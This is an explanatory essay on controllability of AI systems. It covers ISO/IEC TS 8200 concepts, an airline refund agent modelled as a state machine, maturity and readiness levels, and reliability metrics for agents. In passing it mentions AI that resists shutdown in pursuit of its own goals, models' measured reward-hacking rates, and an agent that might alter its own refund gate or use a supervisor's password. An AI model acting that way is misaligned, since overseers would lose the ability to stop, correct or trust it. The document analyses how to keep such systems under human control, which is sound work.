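# Controllability of AI systems: maturity, reliability and the protection of data, the system and its surroundings

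## The standards view: controllability as a function that is built in and tested

An AI system is controllable if an authorised person or an outside program can step in to redirect, limit or stop it. Engineers who write standards treat controllability like a brake, as something to design into the machine, build and test before anyone relies on it. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), numbered TS 8200, sets out this view. It comes from the joint AI subcommittee of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), whose members are national standards bodies. It is a technical specification (TS), which ranks below a full international standard, and its introduction describes it as mainly guidance. The AI Standards Hub (2024), a British catalogue, dates the first stage of the work to August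 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The examples in TS 8200 are accordingly things like a credit-scoring system, a vehicle and a training run, and applying the framework to an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to carry out a task, takes some extra work.

### The definition and its two conditions

TS 8200 takes its definition of controllability from the subcommittee's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Controllability is the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in the system's functioning. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, so it can be a second program.

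The word "authorised" in the definition excludes a thief who uses a supervisor's password to pause the system. The word "external" has larger consequences, because it means that an AI system does not control itself. ISO/IEC therefore regards a controllable AI system as a system of systems, in which one system does the AI work and another makes control possible. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may well make it safer, but does not by itself make it more controllable.

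The word "control" has another meaning in ISO/IEC's risk-management standard, 23894, where it is an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that it has identified as sources of risk. A company can have dozens of such controls, including policies, reviews and sign-offs, without having a switch to turn the system off. TS 8200 uses the engineering sense, in which control means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the intended output, and correcting the difference. An earlier ISO/IEC report on trustworthiness, TR 24028, uses the word in the same sense without defining it. In that report, controllability helps to establish trust, and developers achieve it by giving an operator a mechanism for taking over from the AI system.

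ISO/IEC names two conditions under which a system is controllable:

- The system can represent its states to a controller, well enough for the controller to control it.
- The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and those instructions change its state.

A dashboard that shows a runaway process but offers no commands meets only the condition about representing states. If a system has a stop button but nobody can see its state, it meets only the condition about instructions, and the user will probably press the button too late or when there is no need.

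The committee's original proposal, which BSI (the British Standards Institution) posted for comment under the same title, gives a reason to build in controllability instead of putting all the effort into making the model behave better. Engineers lack a full explanation of deep neural networks, so the behaviour of any system containing them is uncertain. People can intervene without that explanation. For example, a supervisor at an airline can block a wrong refund without knowing why the airline's AI model proposed it. TS 8200 keeps this argument and says that controllability can be important where the underlying technique cannot offer full explainability or verifiable behaviour.

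ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, and this seems plainly right. A law can require that a competent person be able to stop a system, and an employer can train that person, but neither helps if the software has no stopped state and no command to reach it. Adding these later can be hard. If a payment goes from the model's output to the bank in a single step, nobody can intervene in between, and engineers have to rebuild the process to make that possible. Under the proposal, designers should therefore settle the points of handover during design.

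Finally, a claim about a control is easy to check. Testers can see whether the pause command moved the system into its paused state, and they can run the test again if they disagree. There is no comparable test for the claim that a model is trustworthy. I would give this argument the most weight if the list of states were complete, but its completeness becomes a problem later.

The engineering definition assumes a system with a clear boundary and a controller outside it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a paper from June 2026, argues that social and other non-engineered systems need a broader notion of being in control, and that individuals and groups can lose some control through AI behaviour far below superintelligence. TS 8200 offers little help with such losses. For example, an airline can have full control over its AI agent while its passengers lose any practical way of reaching a human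 being.

### States, and why "safe" and "working" are separate questions

In TS 8200, a state is one of several stages or phases of a system's operation, represented by both internal parameters and observable characteristics. A large model has billions of continuously varying internal numbers that no supervisor can act on, so designers map them onto a short list of named states. ISO/IEC recommends that every state be meaningful to the business, last long enough for people to test it and act on it, be visible to qualified people (through logs, for instance), and be reachable through defined operations. A state that lasts only fifty milliseconds is too short for a human controller to act on.

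A transition takes the system from one state to another when some condition holds. The trigger can be a controller's instruction, a rule inside the system, or an event outside it. ISO/IEC distinguishes sufficient conditions, which bring about the transition by themselves, from necessary ones, which must hold but may not be enough. For an agent that pays refunds, a supervisor's approval should be necessary for a refund but not sufficient, since the payment service also has to be running. A stop command should be sufficient to stop the agent. If a designer lets the agent finish its current task first, finishing the task becomes a necessary condition for stopping, and the command is no longer sufficient.

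Transitions also take time and can fail. A system may first launch internal operations and then go through a period of adaptation. For example, a vehicle that has moved from low to high speed adjusts its stability program to the new resistance. When a transition fails, ISO/IEC allows the system to return to its original state and either retry or stay there. That is sensible for most transitions, but after a failed stop, staying in the original state means that the system keeps running.

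TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state counts as unsafe, including any state whose safety is uncertain.

According to ISO/IEC, an AI system can fail to operate as specified without entering an unsafe state. Its example is a system that evaluates credit applications, wrongly predicts the risk of non-repayment and blocks a loan that should have gone through. A system can also enter an unsafe state while operating as specified. For example, a refund agent might follow its specification exactly and pay a fraudster who has logged in with a passenger's stolen password.

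| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Works as specified | The agent refunds the right passenger | The agent refunds a fraudster who passed every specified check |
| Fails to work as specified | The credit system blocks a sound loan | The agent pays the same refund twice |

I think the credit example is less clear-cut than ISO/IEC suggests. The applicant who did not get the loan has suffered an unwanted consequence. By the document's own definition, the state was unsafe if her wishes count, but safe if only the bank's exposure to bad debt counts. TS 8200 ties target states to the requirements of "stakeholders", so somebody has to decide during design whose unwanted consequences count. The distinction is still useful for reading evidence. A buyer who sees an accuracy figure of 99% knows how often the system works, but not how many of the remaining cases were harmless refusals and how many were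 unsafe.

### Control points, handover and cost

A control point is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control. It can be a function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. The span of control is the subset of control points that serves a particular purpose. For example, an airline that wants to stop its agent from paying out money needs to control the refund limit and the agent's access to the payment service, while stopping the agent from talking requires control of the chat connection. If a supervisor cuts the chat connection to stop payments, the control works, but queued refunds still go out because the chat connection is outside the span for that purpose. ISO/IEC considers control effective only if it goes through the correct span, works as intended, and takes place when the system is controllable for that purpose with acceptable side effects.

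Some control points are built for control, while others are ordinary functions that a controller can use for control, such as revoking a password. Using an existing function takes little extra work, but nobody planned for the side effects. If the system that rebooks stranded passengers uses the same password, revoking it may cut off that system too.

Engagement of control is the process in which a controller takes over a set of control points, and disengagement is the process in which it releases them. Together they make up a transfer of control. According to ISO/IEC, a transfer does not itself apply any control. It changes who holds the control points but leaves the points themselves unchanged. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, a paper from December 2025, gives a commercial example from OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked inside a virtual browser,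 where the user took control by hovering over the browser. The user had then engaged control but had not yet corrected anything.

A handover can leave nobody in charge if the software gives up control before the employee has taken it, or give the passenger two answers if the employee starts typing too early. TS 8200 notes that engagement can include a confirmation, which closes the gap in control but adds a few seconds.

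That cost is part of what ISO/IEC calls the cost of control: the resources a controller uses, such as time and energy, and the external effects. The contents list has a separate entry for the cost of a transfer. The proposal states more directly than the published text that the cost of transfer determines how effective controllability is in practice. For example, suppose an airline's agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and passes 5% of them to staff, who need four minutes each to read the conversation so far. That is 400 minutes of reading, most of one employee's working day, before anyone has solved a problem. Under that pressure, managers raise the threshold for handover or staff stop reading, which makes control less effective even though the switch is still there.

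The last term is the out-of-control state, an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for feasible control instructions or cannot execute them. ISO/IEC lists interrupted communication, limited resources and security among the possible causes. The definition does not cover the quality of the system's behaviour. An agent whose command link is down is out of control even if it answers every passenger correctly. If it insults passengers but stops the instant a supervisor tells it to, it is in an unsafe state but still under control. In ordinary speech, and usually in newspaper reports, "out of control" would describe the agent that insults passengers, not the one that has lost its command link.

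### An airline agent as a state machine

TS 8200 defines a finite state machine as a model with a finite number of states and transitions between them. For example, six states are enough to model an airline's customer-service agent that answers passengers in a chat window, looks up their bookings and issues refunds once a supervisor has approved them.

| State | What the controller observes | Who may intervene | What nobody can take back |
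|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | The conversation; a log of the bookings that the agent opens | The supervisor can pause, take over or stop | Whatever the passenger has already read, including another person's data |
| Awaiting approval | The booking, the amount, the agent's stated reason, the waiting time | The supervisor can approve, refuse, pause, take over or stop | Time, and any deadline that passes meanwhile |
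| Issuing a refund | The payment request and the bank's confirmation | The supervisor, until the request goes out; then nobody, until the bank answers | The payment; recovering the money takes a new transaction |
| Paused | The state before the pause; the queue of open requests | The supervisor can resume, take over or stop | The delay to passengers in the queue |
| Handed to a person | Which employee holds the control points, and whether that employee has confirmed | The employee; the supervisor can reassign the case or stop the agent | Whatever the employee writes or pays |
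| Stopped | The process has ended and its access to bookings and payments is gone | An engineer with the right to restart it | Unsaved work; payments already on their way |

A designer learns most from the right-hand column. TS 8200 warns that some side effects of a transition are irreversible, referring mainly to material processing and manufacturing. An agent's irreversible side effects are mostly messages and payments. For example, once a passenger's address has appeared in a stranger's chat window, changing the agent's state cannot undo the disclosure.

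Writing the machine down also reveals difficult cases that a general promise of human control would hide. Suppose the supervisor presses pause after the agent has sent a payment request but before the bank has answered. If the software freezes, it may have no record of whether the payment went through when it resumes, and may send it again. To prevent this, engineers use what ISO/IEC defines as an atomic operation, which a system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform. With an atomic refund, the pause takes effect either before the payment or after it. The supervisor loses a second or two of control, but the airline avoids paying twice.

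Stopping a system is not automatically safe either. If a storm has grounded two hundred flights and an agent is the only thing rebooking passengers overnight, stopping it also has unwanted consequences. Handing over to a person would be better if someone is available. Designers have to choose the target state for each emergency beforehand, and a stop button that always leads to the same state does not replace that choice.

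The table omits the out-of-control state because the airline does not want it, but the agent can enter that state from any running state if it loses the command link. The console would still show "answering", the last status it received. A common remedy is a timer that makes the agent pause itself after thirty seconds without a signal from the console. In TS 8200's terms, this is an automated transition, which the system makes when a defined condition holds, so it does not need a working link.

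### What the tests can show

ISO/IEC sells the full 34-page specification for 159 Swiss francs. The free sample, which ends in clause 6, includes the definitions and concepts but only the headings for the requirements, the levels of controllability and the test methods. The headings list functional and non-functional testing under verification, retrospective validation under validation, and two annexes with examples of the documents that verification and validation should produce. According to the free text, designers should both verify and validate transitions to a target state.

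In general software engineering usage, verification checks the system against its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose in use. Functional tests check whether a function does what it should, and non-functional tests measure how well it does so, including its speed, the load it can handle and its cost.

For the airline agent, the functional part is a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and command. The table specifies a function $\delta: S \times C \to S$, where $S$ is the set of six states and $C$ is the set of the supervisor's seven commands (approve, refuse, pause, resume, take over, hand back and stop). It has 42 entries, including those where the command should change nothing, such as "approve" while the agent is only answering. A tester can try all 42 in an afternoon. But bugs tend to appear in sequences of commands, and there are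 294 ways to start in one of the states and give two commands in a row, even without varying the time between them. An automatic test can still cover that many.

Non-functional tests would measure, for example, the time between the stop command and the agent's last outgoing message, with one conversation open and then with five thousand. Validation has real supervisors use the console to handle realistic cases. In regulated manufacturing, retrospective validation means judging a process already in use from its accumulated records. If ISO/IEC means the same, the airline would use its logs to count how many past pauses took effect before the next payment was sent.

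Good results on all of this would be strong evidence that the system responds as the controller directs, and decent evidence that its surroundings are safe from further actions once somebody has intervened. They would be much weaker evidence that data is protected, because disclosure is usually over before the controller notices it, so even a stop that works in half a second would usually come too late.

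The published text is also weaker on testing than the proposal. The proposal says that the effectiveness of control transfer "needs to be tested", while the published introduction says that the effectiveness of control "can be tested". Likewise, the proposal says designers "should" consider the exact points of handover, while the published version says they "can". In ISO's drafting rules, "should" marks a recommendation and "can" only a possibility. Introductions do not contain requirements anyway, and clause 7 may well be stricter. But a buyer learns little from a supplier's claim that its product follows TS 8200 without seeing the test report.

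### User controllability is about the interface

ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), numbered 25059, uses the related term "user controllability". A quality model is a checklist of characteristics that engineers use to specify and measure a product. This one places user controllability under usability and measures it by how well, and how promptly, a user can step in while the AI system is running. ISO/IEC's evaluation guidance, TS 25058 (2024), also places it under usability, next to learnability and operability. According to TS 8200, 25059 emphasises the interface through which a controller acts, whereas TS 8200 covers the functionality that makes control possible.

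Either can exist without the other. The airline's console might have a large, well-labelled pause button that fails to pause the service half the time, or the pause might work flawlessly but only through a command that two engineers know. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) explains that controllability in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 focuses even more on the human side, estimating whether a driver can react in time, in four classes from C0 to C3.

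Elsewhere, 25059 has a closer match to TS 8200 in "intervenability", the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard. ISO/IEC says the key to intervenability is making it possible to observe the system's state and to move the system from an unsafe state to a safe one, which are nearly the same two conditions as in TS 8200. It also rates intervenability as more fundamental than operability, the ease of running the system through its interface. Someone who wants evidence that a system will stop should ask about intervenability rather than user controllability.

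A second edition of 25059 is in preparation. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026, and ISO/IEC still lists it as a draft. The text circulates in Europe as *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). It takes the terms "controller" and "control point" from TS 8200 and refers readers there for a description of controllability. It now places user controllability under "interaction capability", intervenability under security, and "fail safe" under safety. "Interaction capability" replaced "usability" when the general software model was revised, as ISO/IEC (2026) explains in a draft on measuring quality. The same revision added safety as a characteristic. Because the ability to stop a system is spread over three headings in one table, an evaluator who checks only one of them can truthfully report having assessed that ability and still miss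 what is under the other two.

### States that nobody listed

Everything described so far depends on the list of states. ISO/IEC calls for checking that this list is complete, but acknowledges that nobody can fully do this for deep learning, because the model's "output universe" cannot be determined entirely in advance and unidentified states can always exist.

The admission considerably weakens the standards view. A language model that picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about $10^{470}$ different answers of a hundred tokens, and nobody can sort these into safe and unsafe beforehand. The airline agent passed all 42 tests, but while its console showed "answering" it may have been doing something its designers never thought of, such as reading one passenger's itinerary to another who had asked in an unusual way. That state would have been unsafe,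 but the display would have been accurate, though incomplete, and would have given supervisors no reason to intervene.

One reply, suggested by ISO/IEC's system of systems, is to put the control in the software around the model and have the list of states describe that software. Its engineers decide how many states it has. Suppose the airline's refund gate accepts only a booking number and an amount, so anything else the model writes has no effect. The gate checks that the booking exists, that the total refunded will not exceed the fare, and that a supervisor has approved. As far as money is concerned, each of the $10^{470}$ answers is then either a valid request or no request. The engineers still cannot say what the model will write, but they can say that refunds on a booking will never exceed its fare, and they can test that claim without understanding the model.

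The rule that uncertain states count as unsafe supports the same design. If the surrounding software cannot match a situation to a known state, it can pause or hand the conversation to a person without first identifying the situation.

I find this reply convincing for the refund but much less so for the chat. The agent's chat output is free text, so no gate can reduce it to two cases. A filter can look for booking numbers or promises of money, but one good enough to catch the unusual cases is likely to be another model with unidentified states. The gate also has to stay outside the agent's control, because the finite machine no longer describes the system if the agent can change the gate's code or use the supervisor's password.

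Some failures do not involve the model's outputs. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025) studies loss of control with a hazard-analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control loops. The failures it lists include a wrong control action and a control action at the wrong time. A supervisor who approves a bad refund takes a wrong control action, even if the approval gate works correctly. The list also includes AI that resists shutdown in pursuit of its own goals. TS 8200's condition about accepting instructions rules out this possibility by definition, but a tester would have to rule it out by experiment.

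How short the list of an agent's states can be depends mostly on its tools. A refund form has only two fields, but a web browser or a command line gives an agent an action space nearly as open as its language. An engineer who wants a short list then has to restrict the agent's permissions, for example to a single website or to read-only access to one folder. Each restriction shortens the list but makes the agent less useful, and the developers who sell agents have been moving towards broader tools.

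## The maturity view: confidence from stage of development and record of use

Designers cannot list every state of a deep-learning system in advance, but people discover some of the missing ones by using it. Those who hold the maturity view, mostly safety engineers and managers of large technical projects, therefore base their trust in a system on how thoroughly its builders have tested it and how long it has worked under real conditions.

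In *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, Steimers and Schneider (2022), of the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, count technological maturity among the sources of risk, along with security and hardware. They reason that a new technology may carry risks that are still unknown or can't yet be assessed, whereas an older one has produced data to assess them with. Engineers can guard against a known failure, such as a duplicate refund, but they can't write a test for one they haven't thought of.

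Their own list of risk sources is a good example. They drew it up from research and draft standards, then compared it with fatal accidents of recent years. Weak hardware had contributed to some of the accidents but was missing from the list, so they added it.

Steimers and Schneider suggest using hours of operation in a similar application, together with the incidents users reported during those hours, as evidence of maturity. They also sort technologies into six classes, from "emerging" to "out of service", but these mostly measure adoption. A "preferred" technology, for example, is one that developers already choose for most applications, possibly because it is cheap. They also warn that people become less alert to the risks of old technologies, so the benefit of maturity lasts only if somebody keeps monitoring and maintaining the system.

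### Moving up a level, and back down

Technology readiness levels are NASA's scale for deciding whether a component is ready to fly. They run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the component has worked on a real mission. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale to machine learning and adds a level 0 for theory. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) compares it with similar scales for algorithms, manufacturing and commercialisation, none of which has a level 0.

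A system moves up a level when a review panel accepts the evidence for its current one. At Level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research team, who looks for sound mathematics. By Level 2 the experiments have to be reproducible, at Level 4 the data must come from the real application, and at Level 6 the code must be good enough for a product and comply with the law. The Level 8 panel represents everyone with a stake in the system and checks each requirement against its test. A project can start partway up if it uses an existing model, but it cannot skip levels after that. A system's level is that of its least mature part, so a system that connects an excellent model to an untested payment service counts as untested.

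At Level 4, the airline's customer-service agent would be tested on real past conversations, with no access to the payment service. The team would measure how often the agent proposes the right refund, and the panel would also review privacy and security.

At Level 7 the engineers connect the agent to bookings and payments. Lavin and colleagues recommend a "golden dataset", a fixed set of cases for comparing each model with its successors. They also recommend metamorphic tests, which check whether outputs change as they should when inputs change. If a passenger asks for the same refund in English and then in Spanish, the amount should be the same, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct amount. Other tests insert bad data, such as a fare with its decimal point missing, to see where the error is caught.

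At Level 9, the agent serves passengers while the airline logs the agent's inputs and outputs and watches for drift (a gradual change in the data or in what counts as a right answer). Regular reviews continue. Any change to a component of the deployed version sends it back to Level 7 or earlier.

None of the ten level descriptions includes a test of a stop or pause command, so a system could reach Level 9 without anyone having tried to stop it. An airline that wants this test has to write it into the product requirements, and the Level 8 panel will then ask for the result.

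There is also fairly little evidence that the levels work. Lavin and colleagues describe projects that used them, including several they had worked on themselves, and judge that the teams would otherwise have missed certain problems. They do not compare these projects with similar ones that did not use the levels. One case does illustrate why a record of use is specific to the place where the system was used. After a network of meteor-detecting cameras had spread around the world, fireflies and other insects caused false positives at its stations in Australia and New Zealand.

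### How far existing safety standards reach

Engineers build protective devices, such as the light curtain that stops a press when a hand comes near, to functional-safety standards. The main one, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels. For a protective function that rarely has to act, the lowest level allows up to one failure in ten demands, and the highest requires fewer than one in 10,000. Under the standard, engineers can also argue from a component's history that it is "proven in use".

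ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), numbered TR 5469, deals with how far such standards can cover AI. It sorts AI technologies into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology using existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods, such as further verification and validation, that reduce the risk sufficiently.
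- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and engineers cannot identify additional methods that would close the gap.

A small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might be Class I. The language model behind the airline's chat looks more like Class III if safety depends on what it writes. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023), a set of slides on the draft, lists questions that engineers have to settle for a neural network, including what counts as a correct output, which range of inputs to evaluate and when verification is complete. These questions are hard to answer for a camera that detects pedestrians, and nobody has good answers for free conversation.

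The class depends on the available methods as well as on the technology, so a better test could move an unchanged model from Class III to Class II. The class also does not specify a failure rate. Nemko, a certification company, points out that TR 5469 does not map AI technologies to numerical safety integrity levels.

TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot conform to it. Its successor, TS 22440, will have requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and in August TR 5469 was still the current document. BSI says the new series has the same scope as the old report. That scope includes conventional technology that keeps an AI system safe, such as the airline's refund gate. Engineers can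 use existing standards for this technology.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has issued $n$ refunds without a failure, and each refund independently had the same probability $p$ of failing. The probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

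The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the airline therefore needs about 30,000 refunds without a failure. If one refund fails, the 3 becomes about 4.7 and the airline needs about 47,000 refunds.

An agent that handles 2,000 conversations a day, of which 100 end in a refund, needs 300 days to reach 30,000 refunds, which is slow but feasible. If supervisors stop the agent twice a month, however, a year without a failure gives only 24 trials of the stop command, and the upper bound on its failure rate is still about 12%. Reaching 30,000 trials would take 1,250 years. A long and excellent record of service therefore provides very little evidence of whether the agent can be stopped, and the airline has to produce that evidence deliberately. An automatic test that stops the agent every ten seconds in a copy of the system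 would reach 30,000 trials in three and a half days, although under test conditions.

The formula also assumes that somebody notices every failure. A wrong refund turns up when the accounts fail to balance, but if the agent shows one passenger's itinerary to another, the airline may find out only if the recipient complains. If one disclosure in ten leads to a complaint, 30,000 conversations without complaints imply a disclosure rate below about 1 in 1,000, a limit ten times higher than the one for refunds. A record of use is therefore better evidence that the agent handles money correctly than that it protects data.

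The conversations are probably not independent either. When a storm grounds two hundred flights, thousands of passengers ask nearly the same question, and the airline may learn little more from all their conversations than from a few dozen. Fraudsters distort the calculation more, because they search for a request that makes the system fail and then repeat it. The record also covers only the kind of passengers who produced it. Participants in a healthcare study, *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, similarly worried that the mature performance of clinical AI in one setting might not transfer to another. One participant, whose condition was so unusual that a consultant with decades of experience had never seen it, doubted that an algorithm would do better.

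### When the model changes

Suppliers of language models replace the working parts every few months, unlike most makers of light curtains. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*, from November 2026, lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the airline's supplier replaces the model every three months, the agent issues about 9,000 refunds with each model. Even a perfect record then shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,000, and the supplier replaces the model before the airline can show a lower rate.

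How much of the old record still counts depends on what changed.

| Change | Record that mostly survives | Record that mostly starts again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The refund gate; a stop command that does not rely on the model; the supervisors' practice | What the agent tells passengers, what it requests, how easily people manipulate it |
| New prompt | The same, and some of the model's general habits | Answers on the subjects that the prompt mentions, and possibly on others |
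| New tool | Conversations that do not use the tool | Whatever the agent can now reach, and perhaps the stop command |
| New passengers | Tests of the software | Failure rates measured on the old passengers |

The stop command appears under new tools because a tool can create work outside the agent. If the agent can now schedule a refund for midnight, stopping the agent at eleven may leave the refund in the queue.

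Models can differ greatly, even on the same tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the AI safety startup Gray Swan, which ran many models through the same tests. Rates of reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, both scored 4.1%. If an airline switched between those two, much of its record on reward hacking might still apply, but none of it might apply if the airline changed supplier for a lower price. These rates come from test scenarios, and logs from one deployed agent before and after a change of model would be better evidence.

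Defenders of the maturity view reply that engineers have always changed components, and that the levels exist partly to manage this. Lavin and colleagues cite the principle that in machine learning "changing anything changes everything", and they regard a return to Level 7 as routine. Change control makes sure this return happens. The airline fixes the version of the model, and nobody alters the model, prompt or tools without a recorded decision and a new round of tests. Regression tests then rerun the golden dataset and past failures. After that, the new model can run in shadow mode, where it receives live messages but passengers never see its answers, and then as a canary, serving a small share of passengers before the rest.

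These tests are a good reply to the objection that every update leaves the airline starting from nothing, but each has limits. Fifteen days in shadow mode give 30,000 conversations, but the passenger's later messages respond to what the old model wrote, so shadow mode tests mainly the new model's next reply and not where its own conversations would lead. A canary that serves 1% of passengers handles 20 conversations a day, or 280 in two weeks, and a clean result shows only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The canary is therefore much better at limiting the damage from a bad model than at proving that a model is good. Regression tests look for failures that somebody has already seen, not the unseen ones on which the argument for maturity rested. After a major change, then, most of the model's old record no longer applies. The gate and the stop command can keep their records if they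 run in software that the supplier's updates do not touch, which is another reason to put controls there.

### Mature organisations

The experience of the company that installs a model also carries over when the model is replaced. An experienced team knows whom to call at night and has rolled back a bad update before. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, including responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and the correction of faults. A certificate means that an auditor found such a management system in place, but it does not certify any product.

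Published assessments of developers have the same limit. In the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports top scores, out of 4, of 2.66 (a C+) for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, and failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It adds that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production.

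The grades need some caution. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of A's and F's. The institute also campaigns on the subject. When the grades were published, its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

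The written recommendations are more useful here than the grades, because some concern who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt deployment independently of the executives. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. A buyer can ask any supplier who can stop a release.

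Getting the record of use is harder. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, scores what developers disclose about their models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though a change of criteria may explain part of the fall. Companies now disclose less about, among other things, the use and impact of their models after release. Without the supplier's operating hours and incident reports, a buyer has to start its own record on the day it installs the system.

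## The reliability view: confidence from measured behaviour

A buyer can assess an agent's reliability without waiting for a record of use. Before the agent serves anyone, testers can give it the same tasks many times and measure how often it fails, how much its behaviour varies between attempts and how much damage its failures do. People who rely on such measurements tend to regard a system as under control when it does not fail and produces the intended results.

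Arm, the British chip designer, defines controllability this way in its paper on trustworthy AI. It uses the term to mean preventing system failures, which it calls reliability, and making sure that outcomes are as intended, which it calls predictability. Arm says the term does not mean the general ability to control and contain an AI system. This is one company's definition, and it differs sharply from ISO/IEC's, which requires a controller who can intervene. Under Arm's definition, an airline agent with no stop command would be controllable if it never made a mistake, while an agent that stops within half a second but regularly refunds the wrong amount would not be.

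The framing makes more sense for the systems Arm has in mind, which act without human intervention and so have to get things right by themselves. To make such a system predictable, Arm wants developers to bound its outputs so that other components can rely on them, and to check whether it reacts the same way to equivalent inputs. The airline's refund gate is a bound of this kind. Arm covers malicious actors separately, under security.

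### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a Princeton University group for the International Conference on Machine Learning, turns this general idea into numbers. It starts from the classical definition of reliability: the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. To calculate this probability, an engineer has to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will run under. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of this is settled for agents, since an agent can issue the right refund but skip the identity check, and its users can type anything. They therefore measure behaviours that engineers look for in aviation, nuclear power, rail and similar industries.

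| Dimension | Metric | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by distribution | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by sequence | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and the number of calls vary |
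| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and parameter names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy when users phrase the request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and result |
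| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How bad the violations are when they occur |

For outcome consistency, testers run each of $T$ tasks several times, record the share of successes on each one ($p_1$ for the first task, $p_2$ for the second and so on), and take an average:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2p_1-1)^2 + (2p_2-1)^2 + \cdots + (2p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

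The formula comes from the variance of a result that is either success or failure, $p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives $1-4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that succeeds in 4 of 5 runs therefore scores $(1.6-1)^2 = 0.36$ on that task, and one that succeeds in 3 of 5 scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the same as one that succeeds in all five, because its results are perfectly consistent.

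That last property is deliberate. Suppose two airline agents are each 60% accurate. One always handles cancellations correctly and always gets group bookings wrong, so it scores 1, and the airline can send group bookings to its staff. The other succeeds in 3 of 5 runs on every task and scores 0.04. It might give different answers to two passengers with the same fare and request, and the airline cannot tell beforehand which requests to send to staff instead.

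The score from only five runs, though, tends to overstate the consistency of erratic agents. With $K$ runs, the expected score is $(2p-1)^2 + 4p(1-p)/K$, so an agent that succeeds exactly half the time would score 0.2 on average over five runs, although its true consistency is zero.

Consistency also affects how often an agent succeeds repeatedly at the same task. If every attempt has a 90% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same average accuracy, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of the tasks. With an average accuracy of 90%, the rate of eight successes in a row can therefore be anywhere from 43% to 90%.

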